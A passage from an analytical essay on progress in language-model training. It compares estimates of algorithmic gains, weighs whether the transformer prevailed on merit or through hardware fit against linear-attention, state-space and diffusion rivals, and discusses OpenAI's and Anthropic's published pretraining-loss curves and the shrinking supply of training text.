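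Small experiments miss changes that help only at scale, while estimates from released models mix the effects of better methods and larger budgets. Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent changes are both important, but doubts that either fully explains the estimates of fast progress. His best guess is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. That implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3, which he finds hard to believe from changes to algorithms alone. He also notes that models improved a good deal over a recent year in which training computation grew little, which suggests that data contributed more than scale.

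Estimates can also agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 revision of an earlier post, argues that this is true of three well-known figures of 3 to 4 times a year. They are Ho and colleagues' estimate from loss, Amodei's guess, and a figure based on falling prices.

Controlled experiments covering the period since GPT-2 agree on more than the headline numbers suggest. Refinements to the network contribute a single-digit factor at small scale. Better text contributes more on benchmarks, and reasoning training seems to contribute about as much as better text, in a tenth of the time. Extra computation outweighs all of them if one counts doublings of the training budget. The main uncertainty is how much the network's contribution grows in large runs, where the layers that save computation and keep training stable help most. Cotra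 and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling seven times faster in early 2026, and no controlled study covers the months since then.

### The experiment that would settle it

An experiment to settle the question would extend Patel and Han's grid to larger runs and to post-training. The smallest version would test all eight combinations of network (GPT-2's or a current one), text filtering (2019 methods or current ones) and reinforcement learning (with or without). Researchers would train each combination at three or more widely separated sizes, say 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, because two points can't show whether a gain levels off. They would tune every combination with the same care, then measure its loss on several kinds of unseen text and its scores on tests that nobody had in mind when choosing the training data.

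OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, but the Chinchilla rule calls for nearly 2 trillion in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 2019 condition would have to apply the old filters to a modern crawl. The old network might fail to train at the largest size, which would confirm Patel and Han's point about what model research was for.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was. Magic estimates that its largest run, which used roughly 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, cost about $4 million. Eight runs that size would cost about $32 million, not counting tuning, smaller runs and reinforcement learning. Most universities could not afford that, but a leading laboratory easily could.

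The laboratories may already know much about how much each change contributed. Davidson thinks they probably measure the gains from new methods every few months, at the scale they are then using, and asks them to publish the results. These would show whether a change that gave a 1.2-fold gain in a test run gave the same gain in the final model.

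## Whether the transformer prevailed on merit or through hardware and habit

Developers have changed how attention stores its keys, how many tokens it reads and how it marks word order, but every leading model has kept it. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a survey that found only transformers among the ten best models on each major benchmark. The replacements researchers have proposed for years may be worse, or chips, software and caution may favour attention so strongly that a better design would not get a fair test.

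### What attention does well

Attention lets a chip work on a whole text at once during training. A recurrent network such as the LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, so a text of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 steps in sequence. The largest GPT-2 processes all the tokens together in each block, so only its 48 blocks have to run in sequence.

Transformers keep improving as they grow, and their lead over LSTMs widened with the training budget in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues. Attention assumes little about its input except that it is a set of vectors, so the same layer works on many kinds of data. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) lists image recognition, protein research and code generation among the fields where transformers lead.

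Attention keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token, so a model on page 300 of a document can still copy a phone number exactly from page 3. Most alternatives that use less compute give up some of this ability.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a line of research succeeds because it suits existing chips and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker uses early computing history to argue that a good idea can look like a failure for years because it doesn't suit the machines of the day. Specialized chips make unusual ideas more expensive to try. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to language models and warns that companies may concentrate on transformers and neglect text diffusion (described below), which might be better but lacks efficient hardware.

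GPUs run some calculations much faster than others. The matrix-multiplication units on Nvidia's H100 reach about 990 trillion operations a second, while its general-purpose cores reach about 67 trillion, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The two figures are for different number formats, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a layer that can't use the matrix units could do only about a fifteenth as much arithmetic as attention in the same time.

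Dubach writes that the transformer won because it ran well in parallel on GPUs, which could count as merit or luck. It seems closer to merit. Most recent gains in computing speed have come from doing more calculations at once, so any successor will also need to run in parallel. Fitting the particular matrix units of one company's chips is more like luck.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can also direct the design of hardware. It recommends writing algorithms for new chips before they are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. That takes years, though, and a laboratory designing its next model has to use the chips it already has.

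### Large runs and misleading small tests

Keeping a familiar architecture is partly rational, because a failed training run is expensive. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese laboratory, pretrained its M2 model on 29.2 trillion tokens with 9.8 billion active parameters. By the formula C = 6ND, that took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost nearly $3 million at the price DeepSeek gave for V3. A well-funded company could afford that loss, but it would also lose the months the run took, while its competitors released new models.

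Small trial runs only partly reduce this risk. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at a range of sizes and found that the best one can change with scale. The attention residuals in Kimi K3 may be an example, since they hurt accuracy in Tencent's small tests but helped at Moonshot. Small tests can therefore lead developers to scale up a design that disappoints, or to drop one that would have done best in a large model. This uncertainty favors the transformer, which is already known to work at large scale.

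### Linear attention

The best-developed rival changes one step of attention. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses each raw score directly as the weight on that token's value:

output = Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here q is the newest token's query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of earlier token i. Without softmax, the query can come out of the sum:

output = qᵀS, where S = Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ

S is a table with a row for each entry of a key and a column for each entry of a value. S doesn't depend on the query, so the model can add each token's contribution as the token arrives and then discard that token's key and value. Softmax would prevent this, because it exponentiates every score and divides by a total that differs for every query.

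For a text of n tokens, ordinary attention compares about n²/2 pairs, so doubling the text quadruples the work. Linear attention does a fixed amount of work per token, so doubling the text only doubles the total. *Kimi K3*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the work at about 7 × 128² operations per token for one head of the linear layer in the model of that name. An ordinary head with 128-number keys and values does 4 × 128 operations for every earlier token. By this count, the linear head does less arithmetic for each new token once the text is longer than 224 tokens, and about 4,500 times less at a million tokens.

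Many versions of linear attention apply a function to the queries and keys, then divide by the sum of the scores. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that an attention head of this kind is a recurrent network whose memory holds d² + d numbers, where d is the vector length. In a sense the field has returned to recurrent networks, which the transformer replaced, but in a form that chips can train in parallel.

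The fixed-size memory is also the main weakness. A head with two-number keys and one-number values might store 5 under the key (1, 0) and 2 under (0, 1), so S is (5, 2) and a query of (1, 0) returns 5. If a third token then stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8), S becomes (11, 10) and the same query returns 11. Perpendicular keys don't interfere, but 128-number keys allow only 128 perpendicular directions, and a long document has far more tokens than that.

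Later designs reduce the damage. DeltaNet first reads what the memory already returns for the new key, here 4.6, and writes only the difference of 5.4. S becomes (8.24, 6.32), so the new key returns exactly 10 and the old query returns 8.24, which is wrong by less than before. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the whole memory by a number between 0 and 1 at every step, so that old entries fade. Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version, has a separate fading rate for each row:

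S ← DS

S ← S + βk(v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

D holds the 128 rates and β sets the write strength. After 100 tokens, a row with a rate of 0.99 still holds 37% of its contents, while a row with a rate of 0.9 holds almost nothing. If all the rates are equal, the layer is the same as Gated DeltaNet. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that β is a single number, so the layer can forget each row at its own rate but writes to every row with the same strength.

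### State-space layers

State-space layers come from control engineering, where a small set of numbers summarizes everything a system needs to remember about its past. The basic form is:

h ← Ah + Bx

y = Ch

Here x is the input for the newest token, h is the memory and y is the output. After 50 steps, a token's contribution to the memory shrinks to 0.5% of its original size if A is 0.9, but only to 95% if A is 0.999. Early versions kept A and B fixed after training. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes them from each token, so the layer can retain a name and let a filler word fade.

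Gu and Dao later showed that state-space layers and attention are closely related mathematically. Mamba-2, the second version of their architecture, is linear attention with a single fading rate and without DeltaNet's correction. It failed all three artificial tasks that Moonshot tested it on (reversing a sequence, looking up values by key, and tracking stacks of items), while Moonshot's own design, Kimi Delta Attention, did best. Because Moonshot was comparing its own design with others, and only in two-layer networks, the result mainly shows that the correction matters for exact recall.

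Developers usually mix state-space layers with attention. Dubach reports that AI21's Jamba has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers and produces text three times as fast as Mixtral, a transformer of the same period.

### Why exact attention needs quadratic time

A faster way of computing ordinary attention would make these rivals unnecessary. Duman Keles and colleagues proved that no such method exists if a widely believed conjecture is true.

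Their proof turns a search problem into an attention problem. Suppose you have two collections of n lists of zeros and ones, and want to know whether any list in one collection shares at least t ones with a list in the other. Comparing every pair takes about n² comparisons. Now treat the lists in one collection as queries and those in the other, multiplied by a constant C, as keys, and give every key a value of 1. If attention leaves out softmax's division by the total, the output for a query a is:

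Σ e^(C a · b), summed over the lists b in the other collection

If no pair shares t ones, this sum is at most n × e^(C(t−1)). If one pair does, the sum for that query is at least e^(Ct). Setting C to 2 ln n makes e^C equal to n², so the second number is at least n times the first, or 1,000 times with 1,000 lists in each collection. A method that computed the attention outputs in much less than n² time would therefore also solve the search problem much faster.

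The conjecture that rules that out is the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, or SETH. It concerns the problem of finding a setting of n true-or-false variables that satisfies a list of conditions. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) defines SETH as the claim that for every ε above zero, there is some number k such that no algorithm solves the problem in 2^((1−ε)n) steps when each condition involves k variables. SETH implies that P and NP are different, which nobody has proved, so the bound on attention could fail, though few computer scientists expect it to.

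A thousandfold gap is still detectable when outputs contain small errors, so the bound also covers approximations. For softmax attention, Duman Keles and colleagues prove the bound for exact outputs and for outputs within a fixed percentage of the exact ones, but not for outputs within a fixed absolute error.

They also found a way around the bound by replacing the exponential with the first few terms of its Taylor series, an approximation that takes linear time. But a term of the form (q · k)ᵖ needs vectors with dᵖ entries. For d = 128, that is 128 entries for p = 1 (the linear attention described above), 16,384 for p = 2 and about 2 million for p = 3.

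Dubach goes too far in reading results like this one as proof that the transformer has a ceiling. The theorem is about the time required for the worst possible input, and ordinary text may be much easier. It also leaves open whether a language model needs exact attention. But it does establish that any layer much faster than exact attention on every input must give a different answer on some of them, so developers have to find out whether those inputs matter.

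### Diffusion language models

In its common form, a diffusion language model starts with a stretch of blanks, predicts all of them at once, keeps the most probable predictions and repeats until no blanks are left. If it fills 256 blanks in 64 rounds, it processes 16,384 positions in total, because it recomputes all 256 in every round. An ordinary model generates one token per round, so it would need 256 rounds but process only 256 positions. The diffusion model can still finish sooner, because generating one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle.

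Dubach reports that LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, performed about as well as Llama 3 of the same size and beat GPT-4o at recalling text in reverse order, a task that is hard for models that write from left to right. Dubach also reports that Google's Gemini Diffusion produced 1,479 tokens a second.

Text diffusion is a poor example of the hardware lottery, although *Beyond Moore's Law* presents it as a possible victim. LLaDA, a text diffusion model, uses a transformer without the mask that hides later tokens, so it relies on the same matrix multiplication as GPT-2. It also makes fuller use of the chip while generating. If anything is holding diffusion back, it is more likely quality at large scale, or the amount of reinforcement learning and serving software that developers have built for models that write one token at a time.

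### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax is the best-documented case of a laboratory adopting an alternative to full attention and then abandoning it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model that combined full attention with Lightning Attention, an early form of linear attention without DeltaNet's correction. M2 followed in October 2025 with full attention in every layer. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, total parameters also fell from about 456 billion to 229.9 billion, and active parameters from 45.9 billion to 9.8 billion.

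Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* why MiniMax chose full attention. Small hybrid models had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires connecting several separate facts. MiniMax designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but could not tell whether those tests would predict real performance in a still larger model. Sun adds that measuring performance reliably on hard tasks takes enormous amounts of computation, even though hybrids are meant to save computation.

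The other reasons are about engineering. Memory access limits the speed of many linear attention layers, leaving the chip's arithmetic units idle. These layers are also more sensitive to rounding, which caused trouble during M1's reinforcement learning. Servers normally reuse the cache for text they have already processed when a new request begins the same way (prefix caching), and they speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and discarding wrong guesses. Both techniques are easy with ordinary attention, which stores every token separately, but hard with linear attention, which overwrites its memory. Sun writes that linear attention in theory becomes worthwhile after a few thousand tokens, and that all these problems seem solvable.

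MiniMax also tried limiting some of M2's layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the scores:

| Test | Full attention | Some layers windowed |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating a rare language with the help of one book | 60.0 | 45.0 |
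| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Searching the web (XBench) | 58.0 | 63.0 |

Anyone who had run only the standard benchmarks in the first two rows would have concluded that the windows did no harm, which is why MiniMax distrusted such benchmarks. The windowed model led on web search, as the last row shows, and on one of two customer service tests, although LMSYS's *No Free Lunch* (2025), written with MiniMax, states that every windowed variant did extremely poorly on agent tasks.

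MiniMax made these changes by continuing to train a model that had started with full attention. The experiment therefore tested converting a model, which is harder than training one with windows from the start, as Google did with Gemma. Sun suspects that the heads that look up distant text form early in pretraining and can hardly adjust later.

Many readers took M2 as proof that cheaper attention doesn't work. tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrid models, replied in *Trouble in LA LA Land* that MiniMax had said no such thing. MiniMax's next model, M3 (2026), supports that reading. It uses sparse attention, in which a small extra component picks out 16 blocks of 128 tokens for a layer to attend to. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with grouped-query attention in a model with 109 billion parameters. Quality was about the same, and at a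 million tokens the sparse model processed its input 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. When it launched M3, MiniMax called quadratic growth the "inherent flaw" of full attention.

M3 still supports the hardware explanation. Lai and colleagues kept softmax to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible, and they selected blocks of tokens because selecting individual tokens is hard to map onto a GPU's matrix operations.

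### Kimi Linear

Three days after M2 came out, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported what it described as the first hybrid to beat full attention in a fair comparison. It compared two models, each with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used DeepSeek's latent attention in every layer, and the other replaced it with Kimi Delta Attention in three layers out of four.

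On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the hybrid scored 51.0 and the full-attention model 47.2. On a set of long-text tests, their averages were 54.5 and 52.2. At a million tokens, the hybrid took 1.84 milliseconds to produce each token, while *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports 11.48 for latent attention in the same test, about six times as long. The hybrid also read a million-token input 2.9 times as fast, but the speeds were about equal for texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

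Zhang and colleagues claim a sizeable lead on every task, but their tables show the hybrid slightly behind on several, including two of the long-text tests. The gain is still larger than in most studies of architecture. Part of it may come from two other additions to the hybrid's linear layers, a gate on their output and a small convolution that mixes each token with its near neighbours. In a smaller experiment, though, the hybrid without either one still beat full attention.

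That experiment also varied the proportion of linear layers, with the same computation for every model. *Kimi Linear* reports the perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better:

| Linear layers for each attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Replacing half or three-quarters of the attention layers improved the model, but replacing nearly all of them made it worse than the original. Apparently, attention is worth having in some layers, but using it in every layer is wasteful. The differences are small, though, and MiniMax had drawn wrong conclusions from similarly small models.

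### Hybrids at full size

Alibaba was already using the same ratio. Qwen3-Next, from 2025, had three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer, as does Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters. Nvidia's speed tests of Nemotron 3 Ultra, another hybrid, with Mamba layers, imply that Qwen3.5 was about three times as fast as Kimi K2.6 at similar accuracy and on the same serving software. K2.6 uses latent attention throughout, but it is also a much larger model, so the attention layers explain only part of the difference in speed.

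Kimi K3 is the largest test of a hybrid so far. Raschka describes it as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up almost 60 times. In the summer of 2026, codepointer found that it ranked fourth among 580 models on the index run by the tester Artificial Analysis, with 57.1 points. Claude Fable 5 led with 59.9, and the next open-weight model had 51.1. A hybrid can evidently come close to the best closed models of its time. The score doesn't show how K3 would have done with full attention in every layer, so it can't rule out a loss like the one MiniMax found.

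K3 also shows how much engineering a rival to the transformer needs. Updating the memory one token at a time would take a million sequential steps for a million-token text and leave the chip's fast matrix units unused. Moonshot rewrote the calculation to handle 16 tokens together, which cuts the sequence to 62,500 steps and gives the same result. It also changed the formula for the fading rates, setting a minimum that lets the faster code run safely. The chip influenced the layer's mathematics, much as Hooker would predict.

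Prefix caching was the hardest part of supporting K3, according to vLLM (2026), a widely used program for running language models. The memory in K3's linear layers doesn't keep its earlier contents, so a server must save copies along the way to reuse part of a text. vLLM saves one about every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. By codepointer's figures, one copy for all 69 linear layers takes 222 MiB at two bytes per number. For a million tokens, 32 copies take 7.4 GB, on top of 29 GB for the 24 attention layers. With latent attention in all 93 layers, the cache would be 112 GB, so the copies reduce the saving from nearly fourfold to threefold. Caching is still worthwhile because more than 90% of the input in Moonshot's coding traffic comes from the cache.

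### What each explanation predicts

If attention prevailed on merit, rival architectures should keep underperforming even with fast code and equally careful tuning, and the gap should grow with model size. If it prevailed because of hardware and habit, rivals should improve sharply once good code exists, other laboratories should soon adopt them, and some earlier rejections should prove mistaken.

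Much of what has happened since 2025 fits the second set of predictions. Moonshot published its code with Kimi Linear, and in less than a year Zhipu AI was using the same layer in GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model. Fast code is also getting easier to write, which lowers the barrier that Hooker worried about. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's low-level code optimization.

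No laboratory has released a leading model without any attention, although a purely linear model would be simpler to build than a hybrid and would need far less memory. Several large open models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3, have kept softmax attention in every layer but made it sparse. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot made the remaining 24 attention layers sparse instead of removing them. The ability to look up an exact earlier token seems to be a real advantage, but convenience was probably a major reason for using full attention in every layer.

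A cleaner test would train an all-attention model, a three-to-one hybrid and a model with no attention at several sizes, up to at least a trillion parameters, with separate tuning for each. It would plot loss and scores on recall and multi-hop reasoning against both FLOP and dollars, since only the dollar figure depends on how well the chip suits the layer. If a rival won per FLOP but lost per dollar, attention would have prevailed because of hardware. If the rival lost per FLOP, and by more as the models grew, attention would have prevailed on merit. Moonshot has done part of this, fitting loss curves for full attention and for its hybrid in models with up to 1.7 billion active parameters. It tuned only the full-attention models and reused their settings for the hybrid, which still came out ahead. But the largest of those models has about a sixtieth of K3's active parameters, and MiniMax's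 hybrids also looked fine until they were scaled up.

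## Where practitioners expect the next gains

Laboratories must decide what to work on before they can compare architectures at full size. OpenAI's chief scientist expects large gains from pretraining, while several prominent researchers are looking for a new architecture. Others doubt that enough text is left to train on, or expect AI systems to find the next improvements themselves.

### OpenAI's loss record

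Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November 2026 because he wants laboratories to agree on shared limits, though he accepted that the losses show competitors where the company stands. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761 (47%), and an unreleased model was at 0.732 (48%) that month.

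Pachocki says OpenAI's models became far more capable in mathematics and computer security once they fell below 0.8. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reports in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that at about 0.76 solutions began to arrive one after another in its internal chat. Pachocki expects another set of transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches one half, but nobody knows which abilities those would be. The AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted where on the scale the earlier ones would appear either.

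Scores on familiar tests rise more smoothly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in the training budget if the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. If a model scores 50% and each tenfold increase in budget shrinks the logarithm by 30%, its next two scores are 62% and 71%. Smooth gains can still produce a sudden change on long problems. A proof that needs 50 correct steps succeeds 0.5% of the time if each step is 90% reliable and 36% of the time if each is 98% reliable. So the mathematical results may not require a threshold at 0.76, and the earlier avalanche doesn't imply another at 0.70.

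Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the faster rate continued from Astra, loss would reach 0.70 around April 2027, instead of in 2029 at the old rate. The fit excludes the unreleased model, which is about two months ahead of Astra on the steeper line, roughly what one would expect of a model not yet released.

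The second line is based on few models, and Machine Heart reports that METR's estimate ranges from 4 to 10 times. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so most of the drop came after GPT-5.5. Pachocki concedes that the floor is unknown. The line must flatten eventually, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as variable names, that no model can fully predict.

The record is evidence against the idea that gains from pretraining had plateaued by 2025. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes it as the first such evidence from a closed laboratory. He describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting the model access it. He would still like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

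Pachocki's view would be hard to defend if OpenAI's loss levelled off well above 0.70, or if a model's loss fell below 0.68 and the model could do nothing its predecessors couldn't.

### Two years of research arriving at once

The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the sudden change has an ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems with a base model called Spud. Spud appeared around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research progress coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could quickly follow Spud with larger runs because it had computing capacity that it had not been able to use for pretraining.

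gw infers that Astra's base model, or a close relative, produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in September, five or six months after Spud. By outside estimates, a laboratory's largest training runs take three or four months, so the timing is plausible.

The amounts are plausible too. In the Muon experiments by Liu and colleagues, loss fell in proportion to C^−0.052, where C is training computation. By that curve, getting from o3's loss of 0.902 to Astra's 0.761 takes about 26 times as much computation:

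(0.902 / 0.761)^(1/0.052) ≈ 26

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given loss about threefold a year. At that rate, two years of accumulated methods would provide a factor of 9 out of the 26 implied by Liu and colleagues' curve, and a training run three times as large would provide the rest. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured, 2.1 times a year, the run would have to be six times as large. The 26 could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because Liu and colleagues fitted their curve to small models and different text. Still, a speedup in research doesn't seem necessary to explain anything in OpenAI's record.

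gw does not claim that this is certainly what happened, only that it is the "null hypothesis to beat", and faults METR for leaving it out of its report. A related worry appears in a different argument. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that laboratories under a cap on loss would go on discovering better methods without using them, and that a company that later broke the cap could catch up very quickly with the trend it had left. If gw is right, OpenAI has already been through a catch-up of this kind, though no cap was involved.

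A backlog of research eventually runs out, so it can't be the reason if OpenAI's loss is still falling by 0.156 a year at the end of 2027 and its training runs haven't grown enormously.

### Anthropic's curve

Losses from another company, Anthropic, provide a second check. Kaplan published them on December 4 in reply to Pachocki, and Machine Heart read the values off the charts.

| Developer | Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
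|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
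| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Claude's and GPT's loss curves are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. The curves therefore don't show that Claude predicts text three times as well as GPT. Units alone can make a difference this large. If a token averages 3.5 characters, a loss of 0.9 per token equals a loss of 0.26 per character.

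Anthropic's loss curve has a quite different shape from OpenAI's. Among Anthropic's released models, loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 0.025 a year from there to Fable 5.2. The rate less than doubled, while OpenAI's rose by a factor of seven. Machine Heart describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, but most of the sharp drop is in unreleased models, whose loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. That is about 0.05 a year, three times the rate between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it is based on only three months of data.

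This favours gw's explanation for at least part of the bend. If some industry-wide change, such as AI doing the research, had made pretraining improve seven times as fast, Anthropic should show a similar speedup, since its staff use AI at least as heavily. A smaller acceleration at both companies remains possible because of the unreleased models.

Next year's points on these curves may be harder to interpret. According to Machine Heart, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pachocki wants laboratories to hold back at agreed levels of loss. A flatter curve in 2027 could therefore mean that a company chose to wait, so it would not by itself show that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

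### What the loss figures show about the network

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the architecture, training FLOP or data behind any point on its curve. The figures show that their networks can still learn to predict text better, which counts against the claim that the transformer, or a modified version of it, has reached a ceiling. The figures can't show whether either company changed its architecture. A new kind of layer in Spud would have bent OpenAI's curve, but so would a better optimizer, cleaner data or a larger run, and "two years of research" could include all of these.

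Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress now dominates the growth in model capabilities, so much that a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on any single training run. That is about 30 times the compute used to train DeepSeek V3. If he is right, scale will matter less for the next gains than it did for the last ones. But algorithmic progress in this sense includes improvements to data and post-training as well as to the network.

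Published loss also depends on the choice of test text. Raschka gives deciding how much code to put in the training mix as an example of dull work that still improves pretraining. OpenAI tests on code, so a larger share of code in training would lower its published loss even if the model became no better at predicting anything else. METR observed that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up much less than progress on loss, which would fit this explanation, although the two might diverge for other reasons.

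To learn about architecture from loss, one would need two networks trained on the same text with the same amount of computation. Both companies presumably have many such pairs from their internal tests.

### More from the base models that exist

Some people expect the next gains to come without better base models. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher. They don't argue the point at length, but the jump from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same loss is a precedent. Ivanov also estimates that, at a fixed loss, open-weight models have improved about half as fast as the frontier.

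Anthropic's new figures include a smaller example of models with nearly equal loss but different capabilities. Its unreleased August model had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8 on the company's version of the capabilities index, while Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and scores 179.4. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 4.7 points on the index. Post-training probably explains most of these gaps in score, though the unreleased model may not have finished post-training when Anthropic tested it.

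Kaplan evidently sees room for gains here too. He warns that if laboratories capped pretraining, they would turn to very heavy reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper base models. He says they might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap would not apply.

On the three measures where Epoch AI found faster progress, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On this evidence, reinforcement learning has produced faster, steady progress, so far without the slowdown one would expect from the rapid growth in its cost. The fourth measure is an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem and has no outside tools. Progress on this index did not speed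 up. Epoch AI suggests that laboratories haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of setting, but adds that it has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

The WeirdML results ought to worry anyone who expects post-training to be enough, because a superhuman researcher would need to be good at unfamiliar machine-learning problems. The case for better base models would be much stronger if a laboratory kept adding reinforcement learning to one base model and the model's scores rose only on the tasks it was trained on.

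### How much text is left

Pretraining needs text, and people write it slowly. In a 2024 talk, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the startup Safe Superintelligence, compared this text to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet. Patel and Han (2026) find in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that most of the gain has come from better data. They note that if this is right and the gains from generated text turn out to be limited, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, because filtering can only improve a fixed collection so much. They add that they have no active reason to believe this will happen.

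The way laboratories now divide their computation makes the shortage worse. Patel and Han put leading models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. With a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, the formula C = 6ND gives:

At 20 tokens per parameter: 913 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens

At 2,000 tokens per parameter: 91 billion parameters, 183 trillion tokens

The second model is a tenth the size and needs ten times as much text. DCLM-Baseline, a large filtered web dataset, has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a developer training this way would need either far looser filters or many passes over the same pages. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a small, excellent collection give worse results than one pass over a larger, lower-quality one. If they are right that very large models are less sensitive to poor text, the shortage of good text matters somewhat less.

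The value of generated text is easier to reason about than to measure. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts and a program picks out the successful one. The selection provides about 5.6 bits of information (log₂ 50) that the model couldn't reliably work out before, and the model can learn it by training on that solution. No program can do this for most facts. A model that has never read about the history of a small town can write a thousand fluent pages about it without adding any information. Generated text should therefore extend the supply of training data most in mathematics and code, where reinforcement learning also works best. Patel and Han did not test generated text, and the laboratories, which use it heavily, publish little about how much it helps.

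OpenAI's loss record covers only code, so it is a poor place to look for signs of a shortage. If a model kept improving at code but stopped improving at history or law, the chart would show only the improvement.

A shortage of text would also push developers towards larger, sparser models, or towards designs that learn more from each token. A developer who can't get more tokens can still add parameters, and a mixture of experts allows this without much more computation per token. But under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, even infinitely many parameters would substitute for only about an eightfold increase in text.

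Worry about the supply of human text would ease if a developer whose collection of it had stopped growing still reduced its models' loss, year after year, on newly written text of many kinds. The worry would prove justified if that loss stopped falling while generated text made up a growing share of the training data.

### The search for a new design

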